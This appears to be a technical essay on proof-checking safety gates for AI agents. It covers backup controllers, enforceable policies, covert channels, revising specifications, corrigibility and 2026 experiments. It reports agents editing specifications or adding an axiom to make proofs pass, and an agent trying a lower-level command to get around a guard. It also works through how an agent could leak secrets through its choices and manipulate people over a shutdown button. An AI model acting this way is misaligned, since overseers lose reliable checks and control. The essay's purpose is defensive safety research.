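*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a gate can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as a hardware failure or a clock tick. A gate can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins. But it can't enforce a rule that the system must deliver whatever someone requests within three time units. If time is running out and nothing has arrived, the gate has no action to block, and it can't prevent the next clock tick. Similarly, a gate that can only keep the tank's inlet shut can't enforce a rule that the drain must open within three steps of a storm.

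So the gate needs a way to act, and a backup controller provides one. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha explained in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two programs that sort lists, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proved correct. A small trusted component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or remove any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

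This is still close to a theorem prover, because the checker can test the finished answer before anyone uses it. With an aircraft or a power station, though, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's gate therefore applies a weaker test, accepting a command if it will leave the system in a state that the simple backup controller can still handle.

He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. The proposer can also be a person. After an operation, some patients can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to stay safe however often they press it.

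The gate has to check states beyond the next one. For example, suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 60 metres from a stopped lorry. If it brakes fully, it covers 15, 10 and 5 metres in the next three seconds, so it needs 30 metres to stop.

| Second | Distance to the lorry | Agent proposes | Distance afterwards | Needed to stop from there | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 m | Keep the same speed | 40 m | 30 m | Accepts |
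| 2 | 40 m | Keep the same speed | 20 m | 30 m | Refuses and brakes |

The second proposal would still leave the car 20 metres from the lorry, so a gate that checked only for a collision in the next second would accept it, and a crash would then be unavoidable. Because the gate brakes instead, the car stops 10 metres short of the lorry.

### A backup that nobody has verified

The original Simplex design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which is difficult for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement, so the backup controller can be a neural network and can make mistakes.

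Whenever the agent proposes a command, the backup controller writes a list of commands that starts with it, such as "keep the same speed, then brake four times". The gate calculates the states that the list would lead through. It accepts the list only if all of them are safe under every disturbance the model allows, and if repeating the last command forever is also safe. Mehmood and colleagues call such a list permanently safe. The gate stores the latest list it has accepted and carries out the next command on it. If a new list fails, the gate continues with the old one.

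Let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows x after command u and disturbance w. The recovery condition is then:

> A command u is recoverable in state x if, for every disturbance w, a permanently safe list of commands exists from f(x, u, w).

In the first second, the car's gate stores the list above, which would stop the car 10 metres short of the lorry. One second later, the agent again proposes to keep the car's speed. The new list would take 50 metres to stop the car, which has only 40, so the gate rejects it and carries out the next command on the stored list, which is to brake.

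The safety proof is an induction like the one for a theorem prover's kernel. The gate starts with a permanently safe list and replaces it only with another permanently safe list, so it always has one, whatever the agent and the backup controller do. This also deals with slow checks, because if the gate runs out of time, it drops the new list and carries on with the stored one.

A gate that rejected every list would satisfy this theorem too, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent's commands always go through if the agent proposes only recoverable commands, and the backup controller and the gate always find and accept a safe list when there is one. They also tested the design in simulations of up to 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle under the control of neural networks. Aircraft collided under the networks alone, but with the gate, the 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart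 and moved in something like a roundabout.

This design is behind Ammann's suggestion, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that a gate could verify an agent only a couple of steps ahead. That is enough for the agent's own commands, but the list that follows them has to be safe forever. The gate saves work only if the list ends in something easy to keep safe.

### Where no trusted backup exists

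Vehicles often have such an ending. A car can pull over, and a drone can land. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fast aircraft could fly in non-crossing circles until a person takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a preset manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so that even a good backup designed for the intact machine fails on the damaged one. If the car's brakes have failed, the commands in its stored list do nothing.

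For much of the work people want to give AI agents, nobody has a backup to begin with. An agent defending a hospital's network can't safely stop, because the intruder will carry on, and disconnecting the network may shut down equipment that patients need. The safety theorem assumes that a permanently safe list exists at the start. Without one, it guarantees nothing, and refusing the agent's proposal may be more dangerous than accepting it.

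Some software tasks are easier to stop safely. If the gate stops an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, the records may be unusable. Database engineers solve this with transactions, which either finish or leave the database as it was. If the gate stops the agent during a transaction, the database is unchanged, much as rejecting a proof changes nothing. But a transaction can't undo effects outside the database, such as an email the agent sent along the way.

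### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

If a kernel accepts a proof of A and a proof of B, then "A and B" is also a theorem. Permissions don't combine as reliably. A company may let an agent read confidential files and let it send messages, but forbid it to send anything after it has read one.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), uses this rule as an example. A gate can enforce it with one bit of memory:

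```
No file read yet:    read a file     allow it, and remember
                     send a message  allow it
A file has been read: read a file    allow it
                     send a message  stop the program
```

The gate has to recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deep inside the system. If several agents can pass data to one another, the gate's memory also has to be shared across all of them. Otherwise one agent could read the file and another could send it.

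A gate of this kind can check only the steps the program has taken so far, and all it can do is stop the program. Schneider then proves that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions.

```
1.  Each run of the program either obeys or breaks the rule by itself,
    whatever happens in other possible runs.
2.  If a run has broken the rule, no continuation can repair it.
3.  Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.
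```

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. "Never send after reading" is a safety property, but "every customer who pays eventually gets served" is not. A customer who is still waiting may be served tomorrow, so the gate never reaches a point where it should step in. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the delivery deadline meets them all and the gate still can't enforce it. A gate with a backup controller can do more, because it can make the delivery itself.

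Enforcing a rule step by step can also lead an agent into a dead end. The gate lets the agent read a file and then refuses to let it send the report that was its whole task. Looking ahead helps here. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) calculates the highest probability that an agent could reach an unsafe state within k steps using only permitted actions. Call it V(k, s) for an agent in state s. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. In a safe state:

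```
V(0, s) = 0
V(k, s) = the highest average of V(k − 1, next state)
          that any permitted action can give
```

Suppose one file in ten contains a secret, and a message sent after the agent has found a secret reaches an outsider one time in five. An agent that has read nothing can't cause a leak in one step. It can cause one within two steps with probability 1/10 × 1/5, or 2%, and within three steps with probability 5.4%. If the agent can go on reading and sending without limit, a leak becomes practically certain, although each step looks harmless or nearly so. If the gate forbids sending once the agent has found a secret, the probability of a leak is zero for any number of steps.

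The bound holds for every agent that keeps to the permitted actions, including one trying to cause a leak. It depends on the model having the right probabilities and a state that includes everything from the agent's history that affects what happens next. If the model leaves out a copy of the file that the agent saved yesterday, the calculated probability of a leak can be zero even when the agent sends the copy.

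### Actions that nobody can undo

Mathematicians can withdraw a false lemma and recheck everything that relied on it. Kang and Kim recall that in the usual definition of a safety property, the bad event is "irremediable" once it happens. A bank may be able to reverse an agent's mistaken payment, but an agent's disclosure of a medical record can't be undone.

An action can be irreversible without being bad. If the tank has no drain, every litre added stays there and leaves less room for rain. As long as the model is right, the recovery condition handles this correctly, because it rejects any command that would remove the last safe way to continue. If the model is wrong, only a reversible action leaves time to notice and correct the mistake. That is a good reason for the gate to use wider margins for irreversible actions, even when it has a valid certificate for them.

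Designers can also make some actions reversible for a while. An email service can hold each message for a minute before sending it, so the gate or a person can cancel it. But the facts that made the message safe may change during that minute, so the gate has to check them again just before the message goes out.

### Messages hidden in a choice

Schneider's first condition excludes rules about information flow, such as "the agent must not reveal the password". Suppose the agent safely adds 3 litres to the tank. This run alone doesn't show whether the agent would have added 4 litres if the password had been different. If it would have, anyone who can read the gauge has learned something about the password.

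An agent that can choose among N acceptable options can convey up to log₂ N bits with each choice, even if every proposal has a valid certificate. If a valve has 1,024 acceptable settings, each choice can convey 10 bits. At one choice an hour, the agent can send 240 bits a day, enough for a 30-character password.

The certificate can also carry hidden messages, because a true statement usually has many proofs and an agent can choose among them. The 13 million lines behind Fermat's Last Theorem could contain a long message, and the theorem would still be true. A gate can close this channel by deleting each certificate after checking it, but this prevents the independent audits that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI want.

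The proof of uniqueness that Ammann proposes would leave the agent only one bit, which is whether it answers or declines. For an answer y, the certificate has to establish:

> y meets the specification, and every z that meets the specification equals y.

The wording of the task affects whether an accepted answer can carry information chosen by the agent. If the task is to list the prime factors of 91 in increasing order, the only correct answer is 7 and 13. If the task is to name any one prime factor, the agent can choose between 7 and 13, and that choice can carry one bit of information.

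The limit of one bit applies to each question, so an agent that answers or declines 1,000 questions can send 1,000 bits. The owners could reduce this by switching the agent off for good the first time it declines. The agent could then choose only when to decline, if at all, which gives 1,001 possibilities and just under 10 bits for the whole series. But this would also permanently switch off an honest agent the first time it met a problem it couldn't solve.

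### How many tasks have one right answer

Calculations generally have a unique answer, and so do yes-or-no questions with a definite truth value. Sorting a list of different numbers and decoding a file in a fixed format also have one. These tasks can be valuable, particularly when the answer is hard to find.

In most of the work in this account, more than one proposal could pass the check. Mehmood and colleagues note that several permanently safe lists can exist from the same state, so there is usually more than one safe way to control a vehicle or a power grid. In verified software, which ARIA's programme now concentrates on, more than one program can always meet the specification unless it dictates the code itself, because a programmer can rename a variable or add an instruction that does nothing. A theorem also usually has more than one proof, although the question of whether it is true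 has only one right answer.

People can sometimes make an answer unique by asking for the best one. "A safe amount of water" allows many answers, while "the largest safe amount" allows only 8 litres. However, proving that an answer is the best can take vastly more work than checking that it is acceptable. A delivery company can easily check that one route meets every deadline, but to prove that no shorter route does, it has to rule out all the others. The best answer under the model, such as the 8 litres, may also leave no margin for errors in the model.

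Ammann also offers a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry. For the tank, the gate can round every proposal down to a whole number of litres. The choice is then among nine amounts, from 0 to 8 litres, so it can carry about 3.2 bits instead of 10, and no proof of uniqueness is needed. The building gets up to a litre less water each time, which hardly matters.

Rounding does little harm here because the building doesn't need precise amounts. In other tasks, the value of the agent's advice lies in which option it picks. If an agent has to pick the best of 1,024 delivery plans, any of which might be the best, it needs 10 bits to name its choice. A gate that allows only 3 bits has to cut the list to eight plans first, without the agent's help.

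## Who may change the specification, and what a change breaks

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians counted 1 as a prime number, but mathematicians today do not. The new definition made some old theorems awkward to restate. None became false, because each is still true of the numbers it was originally about. Anyone who wants a theorem about primes under the new definition can prove one.

A gate applies its rule every time the agent proposes something, so the rule has to suit the present situation as well as the one its owners had in mind when they wrote it. Suppose the owners of the water tank set a limit of 100 litres because the floor could carry no more. If they later put a washing machine beside the tank, 100 litres may be too heavy. The gate will still accept certificates for that amount, and each will correctly prove that the tank stays within the 100-litre limit.

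Software proofs age in the same way. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. The proofs show that six operations fail, as they should, while the system is paused, for inputs within stated bounds. They are based on Ethereum's London rules, which took effect in 2021, and Ethereum has updated its rules several times since. The theorems are still true under the London rules, but anyone who relies on the theorems today has to check whether the later updates matter.

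### Wrong from the start or wrong by now

Specification drift is a growing mismatch between a fixed specification and what its owners want or the world requires. Some specifications don't drift but are wrong from the start. The gate behaves the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ.

One of the programs that Zhai and colleagues' agents worked on splits a sentence into words. Its specification recognised only 4 of the 29 characters that Python treats as whitespace. A careful reader with a Python manual could have spotted the error at once. The corrected version lists all 29 and names the versions of Python and Unicode (the international standard for characters) that it follows. Naming the versions helps because the list can change. In 2013 Unicode stopped classing the Mongolian vowel separator as whitespace, so any specification that had copied the older list became out of date without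 being edited.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe a more serious mistake of the first kind. They used AI agents to prove in Rocq that xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching, works correctly. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk rather than the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had noted this in one bullet point of a long design document, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They learned of the assumption only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

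A review before the gate goes into service can catch mistakes like these, but it can't account for a law that parliament passes three years later. To deal with drift, somebody has to keep checking the rule against current conditions, and somebody needs revision authority, the power to change the rule that the gate enforces.

### A stricter rule can come with a proof

Suppose the owners lower the limit from 100 litres to 95. A kernel can check that the new rule implies the old one:

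> next level ≤ 95  →  next level ≤ 100

Every action that the gate approves under the new rule therefore also satisfies the old rule, even if the person or program that proposed the change is untrustworthy. Raising the limit to 105 would instead let the gate approve actions that violate the old rule.

| New rule, replacing "at most 100" | Actions approved afterwards | Certificates written beforehand |
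|---|---|---|
| At most 95 | Still satisfy the old rule | May fall short of the new rule |
| At most 105 | May break the old rule | Still valid |
| Between 20 and 105 | May break the old rule | May fall short of the new rule |

The last row could arise if a fire regulation required a reserve of 20 litres and the owners also had the floor strengthened. Neither the old rule nor the new one implies the other. The owners could add the reserve at once, because an extra condition always makes the rule stricter, and decide on the higher limit separately.

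A revision can be provably stricter than the current specification and still do harm. The rule "no level is acceptable" implies every other rule, so a gate that accepted any provably stricter revision would let anyone who can submit one cut off the building's water.

The proof also depends on the symbols keeping their meaning. If a contractor fits a new gauge that reads in US gallons, "at most 95" looks stricter than "at most 100" but allows about 360 litres. Kang and Kim's schema, the link between each symbol and what it represents, has to stay the same between versions, and the checker can't verify that it has.

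### A stricter rule can leave nothing to accept

Suppose the tank contains 97 litres when the owners lower the limit to 95. There is no rain, and the drain can remove 1 litre per step. Even if the agent adds nothing and opens the drain, the next level will be 96, which is still over the limit. The gate therefore blocks every action, including opening the drain, which is the only way to bring the level within the limit.

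The backup controller doesn't solve this automatically. In the design by Mehmood and colleagues, the gate would have checked its stored list of commands against a limit of 100, so the owners have to recheck the list under the new rule before they switch over.

They can avoid the trap with a temporary rule:

> next level ≤ the larger of 95 and (current level − 1)

At 97 litres, this requires the next level to be at most 96 and the one after that at most 95, after which the rule is the same as the permanent limit. The temporary rule is also stricter than the old one. If the current level is at most 100, the right-hand side is at most 99, so the tank never exceeds its old limit on the way down. If up to 2 litres of rain could fall at each step, though, the drain might never lower the level to 95, and the owners would need a pump before they could promise that limit.

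An expiry date on a rule raises the same difficulty. It would require the owners to review the rule regularly, but if they forget, the gate has no valid rule for accepting anything. Letting the rule expire is safe only if the backup controller can manage the tank from whatever state the tank is in at that moment.

### A looser rule needs an outside authority

The checker can't approve a limit of 105 litres by comparing it with the old limit, because 101 litres satisfies the new rule and breaks the old one. It can approve the change only if the owners have also given it a more basic rule. Suppose that rule limits the total weight to the 130 kilograms the floor can carry, and the empty tank weighs 20. The agent can then raise the water limit to 105 by proving that 105 + 20 ≤ 130.

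This reduces the number of decisions that need a person, but somebody still has to decide whether the floor can carry 130 kilograms. If the agent proposes 150, a proof from the existing rules won't help, so an engineer has to inspect the floor.

The xv6 proof has a similar structure. Its agents wrote about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to audit all of these lines closely, because the specifications serve only to prove a theorem about the whole system, and Rocq rejects that proof if a specification is too weak or contradicts another. The theorem covers what a user sees on the console. For instance, after the user types `echo hello world`, the output must be "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. People have to get this statement and the definitions it relies on right. Together they come to about 4,600 lines, plus some 21,000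 lines of the official processor model. That is far less than the 85,000 lines of function specifications or the 1.6 million lines of Rocq in total, but much longer than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Four ways to assign the authority

| Arrangement | Who can loosen the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen rule | Nobody | It can't follow changes in the world |
| Revision signed by people | Whoever holds the signing keys | They have to notice the drift and write a correct rule |
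| Agent proposes, people approve | People, working from the agent's draft | They may approve something they have misunderstood |
| Agent revises on its own proof | The agent, where its existing goal supports the change | It can't correct a mistake in that goal |

A frozen rule is the closest to a theorem prover, where the statement is fixed before anyone searches for a proof. It suits a short-lived gate, or a limit that depends on something stable, such as the strength of a floor. If the owners later need a different rule, they have to retire the gate and build another.

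Requiring a digital signature lets people revise the rule without letting the agent revise it too. The gate can easily check that the signature is valid, but a valid signature shows only that somebody used the key. Since a checker can confirm that a new rule is stricter, the owners could reasonably accept one signature to tighten the rule and require several to loosen it. The gate should still check that a stricter rule allows some next step from the present state.

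It makes sense to let the agent draft revisions to the specification, because it may be the first to notice that the specification no longer fits. The agent also has the most to gain from a looser rule if the gate keeps refusing its proposals. People can use the kernel to check what a draft implies, but they have to judge for themselves whether they want the change.

### Agents that judge a new goal by the old one

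Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out an extreme version of revision on the agent's own proof. A Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its surroundings and its utility function, a formula that scores how well things go. The machine searches for a replacement program and a proof of this inequality:

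> expected utility of switching to the replacement now > expected utility of carrying on

When the machine finds both a replacement and a proof that running it is better than carrying on, it runs the replacement. Carrying on includes the chance of finding something better later, so the machine does not settle for a small improvement if it would do better to wait. It has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove.

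Both sides of the inequality use the machine's present utility function. Schmidhuber lets the machine change that function, but only if the change is provably better according to the old one. For example, if the function takes an hour to compute, the machine could replace it with a faster one that ranks every outcome in the same order, because this would save time. But suppose the function rewards keeping the tank as full as possible, and the owners now want it half empty in winter. Their revision is worse according to the old function, so if the machine's axioms are true, it will never find a proof that the revision is better.

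*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a stronger conclusion for its own model of an agent. If the agent judges changes by its present utility function and makes only those that bring a strict gain, it never modifies that function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt and colleagues, distinguishes changing an agent's policy, which is how it chooses actions, from changing its utility function. The consequences are mostly similar, but one problem arises only when the utility function can change. An agent that scores its future with the utility function it will have then can install one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function.

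A gate can fail in the same way if it requires only a proof that the agent obeys the revised rule. The agent can submit the rule "any level is acceptable" and prove that it obeys. The gate therefore has to use the old rule as the standard, but then it can't correct an error in the old rule, and people have to do so.

### When the agent has a reason to resist

An agent that judges everything by its present goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction. Such an agent must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair or report broken safety measures, and any agents it builds must be corrigible too.

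A shutdown button can serve as the simplest case of correcting an agent. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the agent's ordinary utility function determines its score. If they press it, the agent gets a fixed reward for shutting down. The difficulty is choosing that reward.

Suppose carrying on normally is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the programmers will press it with probability 50%. The agent can also spend 1 point on discouraging them, which lowers the probability to 10%, or on provoking them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected score is then:

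| Agent's choice | Reward for shutdown is 5 | Reward is 10 | Reward is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on normally | 7.5 | **10** | 12.5 |
| Discourage pressing | **8.6** | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Provoke pressing | 5.4 | 9.9 | **14.4** |

The agent does best by keeping people away from the button if the reward is 5, and by alarming them into pressing it if the reward is 15. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough reward always makes it worthwhile to manipulate people into not pressing the button, and a high enough reward always makes it worthwhile to manipulate them into pressing it. In their simple model, setting the reward to the best score available without a press, which here is 10, removes both incentives. But an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it if it breaks. None of the proposals they examine meets all their requirements.

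They also doubt that penalties for deception would work, because the agent would still search for ways to influence people that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

A gate is this kind of restraint. The objection has limited force for ordinary certificates, because a sound checker rejects a bad proof whatever the agent's motives. It has more force for revisions to the rule. If the last step is a person reading a proposal, the agent's motives can affect the proposal's wording, timing and omissions, and no kernel checks those. The gate's guarantee holds for every action and certificate under a given rule, but it doesn't extend to the ways an agent might persuade the owners to sign a different one.

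### What AI provers did with specifications in 2026

The xv6 project shows that an agent can interfere with a specification without any sign of wanting to resist anyone. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to prove that `ialloc`, a function involved in creating files, was correct, the agent changed xv6's code and added an axiom, covering up a bug it had not spotted. A theorem prover's kernel accepts axioms without proof, so adding one changes what the check means without changing the theorem's wording. Rocq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the project produces this list automatically, so people can see any addition.

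Early in the project, each function's specification and proof shared a file. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined its terms until it guaranteed little or nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attribute this to confusion about the rules. They moved specifications, code and proofs into separate files, so it was clear which ones an agent was supposed to edit.

Philipp (2026) goes further in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* and locks the specification. In this project, AI agents wrote programs that check the answers of automatic solvers, along with proofs that the checkers are sound. The agents also wrote the specifications, but each one was trusted and frozen only after a person had checked whether it matched the intended meaning and other agents had searched for counterexamples. An agent that finds a frozen specification unworkable can report a conflict, with evidence,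 but can't edit the specification to resolve it.

Philipp tested the lock with three unauthorised edits, and two got through because the lock covered the agents' editing tools but not ordinary shell commands that write to a file. After Philipp fixed this, the lock stopped all three edits in a repeat test. But the guards still run under the same user account as the agents. An agent that wrote to the file through Python could get past the lock and update the stored fingerprint that should reveal the change.

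Agents do look for ways around a guard. In one case, a guard blocked an agent from deleting a leftover code branch during a legitimate clean-up. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. The verified checkers, by contrast, rejected every false certificate in the test. The authority to change the specification therefore needs protection that the agent can't reach, such as a signing key on another machine.

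Human review also has to be more than a formality. One of the project's specifications failed four of six independent reviews before Philipp froze it, although the automatic validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer got a spurious query through the whole system, which reported it as validated and certified. Almost all the project's agents use the same model, as Philipp acknowledges, so agents that review each other's work may miss the same things.

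### Redoing the proofs

When a rule, model or program changes, somebody has to repair the proofs that relied on the old version. In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported how much work it took to re-verify the seL4 microkernel after some changes. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took less than a person-week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. It added a kind of permission that the microkernel creates during a call and deletes after one use, which broke invariants that proofs throughout the system depended on.

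In 2021, Talia Ringer and colleagues built a tool that automatically repairs Rocq proofs when a programmer replaces a data type with an equivalent one. This works because the old and new types carry the same information. A new safety rule usually isn't equivalent to the old one, so the old proof may have no counterpart under the new rule.

AI agents have greatly reduced the work of routine proof repairs. The xv6 proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled program, so any change to the source code moves addresses and breaks proofs. The project updated the source 26 times. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person. The longest took 12.2 hours. That update added a check to the program, so the specification changed too, and most of the addresses moved. An update to the processor model that required new proofs about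 memory took 10.9 hours.

These figures are not directly comparable with seL4's, because the systems and proofs differ and an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. They do suggest that a different part of the work now takes the most time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing existing specifications took longer than anything else. Strengthening the guarantee for one system call could affect many files, and they often discovered what was missing only after another failed attempt, which took about an hour. Some agents that were given an unclear goal spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof.

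The owners of a gate can prepare for changes they expect. The barrier for the tank's slow valve was x + v(v + 1)/2 − 100, where x is the level and v the flow. Replacing 100 with a letter L leaves the algebra unchanged:

> B(x, v) = x + v(v + 1)/2 − L

One proof then covers every limit, and after a revision the gate only has to check that B is at most zero in the tank's current state. This doesn't help with unanticipated changes, such as a valve that closes differently.

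The urgency of the repair depends on whether the change loosens or tightens a rule. If the owners are loosening it, they can keep enforcing the old rule until the new proofs are ready, and lose only some convenience. If they are tightening it because of a newly discovered danger, every hour under the old rule carries a risk. They may have to let the backup controller take over before the proofs are finished, provided it can keep to the new limit.

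### How much of what people want a rule must capture

Critics of specification-based safety say nobody can write down everything people want. Soares and colleagues argue that people are less likely to specify a goal perfectly on the first try as goals become more complex, because a capable system finds solutions that satisfy the goal as written but not as intended. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of its designs used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

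Philipp could enforce the integrity of a specification, within limits, but concludes that its adequacy "cannot be proved". Philipp describes one checker that secretly rejects some valid certificates and another that copies its input to an outsider. Both would satisfy the project's soundness theorem, which requires only that whatever the checker accepts is correct.

Advocates reply that a gate does not need a complete account of human wishes. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences leaves out nearly everything that matters to people, but it would still stop a synthesis machine from making an unlisted virus. A short, explicit limit also makes mistakes easier for reviewers to find. Zhai and colleagues prepared a sound and a defective version of each of 12 small verification tasks, and all 24 versions passed their proofs. AI auditors then found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions.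 That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the defects in tasks with a clearly stated scope, and with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%.

A simple check can catch some mistakes without an auditor. In other tests by Zhai and colleagues, AI agents proved claims about a loop only for inputs of zero or less, leaving out the positive inputs that mattered. A check against a few required inputs rejected those claims.

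The advocates' reply works for dangers that people can name and measure. Such limits also go out of date more slowly, since the strength of a floor changes less often than its owners' plans for the water. But a narrow limit leaves much behaviour unrestricted. The xv6 theorem does not require the computer to print anything, and the tank's limit allows the agent to leave the building without water. People can add more limits, but each one makes the set harder to review and makes it more likely that no action will pass the gate. For an agent with an open-ended job, such as running a company's correspondence, the list might never cover enough.

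For the tank, a narrow rule is enough to protect the floor. The owners can understand it without help and compare it with an engineer's report, but they still have to remember it when they buy a washing machine.

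## Where a proof-style gate has worked for agents

As with the tank, the gates that researchers built for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly enforce narrow rules, such as staying within a battery's capacity or a daily payment limit. The gates differ greatly in the quality of their supporting evidence and in how much they rely on assumptions.

### Accepting part of a plan

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines an exact solver with a language model. The solver can run a home battery or a group of power stations safely, but it is slow if it has to run at every step. The language model can quickly draft several steps at once, but nobody can rely on the draft.

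Their gate has three trusted parts. A verifier simulates the drafted actions in order and stops at the first one that would break a limit. A cost estimate predicts what the remaining steps would cost if the solver took over. The solver itself is the backup controller. The gate looks at each safe prefix of the draft, meaning its first action, its first two actions and so on, and keeps the longest one that passes this test:

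> cost of the prefix + estimated cost from where it ends ≤ (1 + τ) × estimated cost from here

The tolerance τ sets how much extra cost the owners will accept. Suppose a 10 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery holds 4 kWh, and a model drafts four hourly actions: charge 3, charge 2, discharge 1, charge 3. The estimated cost from here is 200 cents, so a tolerance of 4% allows up to 208 cents.

| Actions kept | Charge afterwards | Cost so far | Estimated cost from there | Total | Result |
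|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 kWh | 60 | 143 | 203 | Passes |
| 2 | 9 kWh | 95 | 111 | 206 | Passes |
| 3 | 8 kWh | 100 | 115 | 215 | Safe but too expensive |
| 4 | 11 kWh | | | | Breaks the limit |

The gate carries out the first two actions and drops the rest. The model then drafts again from the new state. If the first action fails, the solver chooses one action, which the verifier also checks.

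The safety proof is short. The gate carries out only actions that the verifier has passed, and the solver can always supply such an action. This second claim is an assumption, like the permanently safe list in the black-box Simplex design. The proof doesn't depend on the cost estimate, so a bad estimate can waste money but can't break a limit.

The bound on cost does depend on the estimate. If it is never wrong by more than ε, replacing estimates with true values in the test adds at most (2 + τ)ε for each accepted prefix. When the inequalities for a whole day are added up, the intermediate values cancel. The extra cost compared with using the solver at every step is then at most the sum, over all accepted prefixes, of

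> τ × true cost from where the prefix starts + (2 + τ)ε

plus any losses from the steps the solver takes itself. With a tolerance of 4% and an estimate accurate to 5 cents, the error term comes to 10.2 cents per prefix, however many actions the prefix contains.

### What the battery experiment showed

Zhou and colleagues tested six language models on a simulated battery, using records of real household electricity use. Each model ran 50 episodes of 24 hourly steps, drafting four steps at a time. The prompt included the battery's charge and limits, and a forecast of demand, solar output and prices.

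| Model | Episodes with a violation, ungated | Episodes with a violation, gated | Extra cost, gated | Solver calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 0% | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | 0% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

The 98% highlighted in the paper's abstract is for one model. Four of the six models broke no limits even without the gate, so the gate only made their plans cheaper. Qwen3-8B's ungated plans, for example, cost 35% more than using the solver at every step. Gemma-4-12B broke a limit in nearly every episode, but enough of its drafted actions were good that the gate avoided two-thirds of the solver calls.

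The proof predicts the zeros in the third column, because the verifier has an exact model of the simulated battery. Fifty episodes without a violation would be weak evidence by themselves, since they are compatible with a violation rate of almost 6%.

An attacker that knew every detail of the gate and looked for the worst violations broke a limit in every ungated episode and in none of the gated ones. As with a kernel, the attack only affected running time. It made the solver act at every step, so the gate saved no time.

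The cost allowance was less reliable. In a second problem, deciding which power stations to switch on, an attacker that maximised cost without restraint pushed every accepted prefix over its nominal allowance, though it still broke no limits. Zhou and colleagues measure the error of their cost estimate on ordinary runs, and an attacker can steer towards states where the estimate is less accurate.

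The power-station problem also shows why the gate is worth having. The solver took 11 to 28 seconds of computing time per decision, while the check took less than half a millisecond. With Qwen3-8B drafting, episodes ran 2.96 times as fast on average, at 2.1% extra cost, although the total time for all 50 episodes only halved. When both methods had the tight tolerance of 4%, the language model's speed-up in total time was 1.85, only slightly better than the 1.79 achieved by a simple rule that keeps the same stations running.

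The untrusted model mostly contributes speed, by saving the trusted solver some work. The design requires that solver to already have a safe answer in every state the system can reach. A theorem prover needs no such solver. If Claude had failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, there was no trusted program to produce the proof instead.

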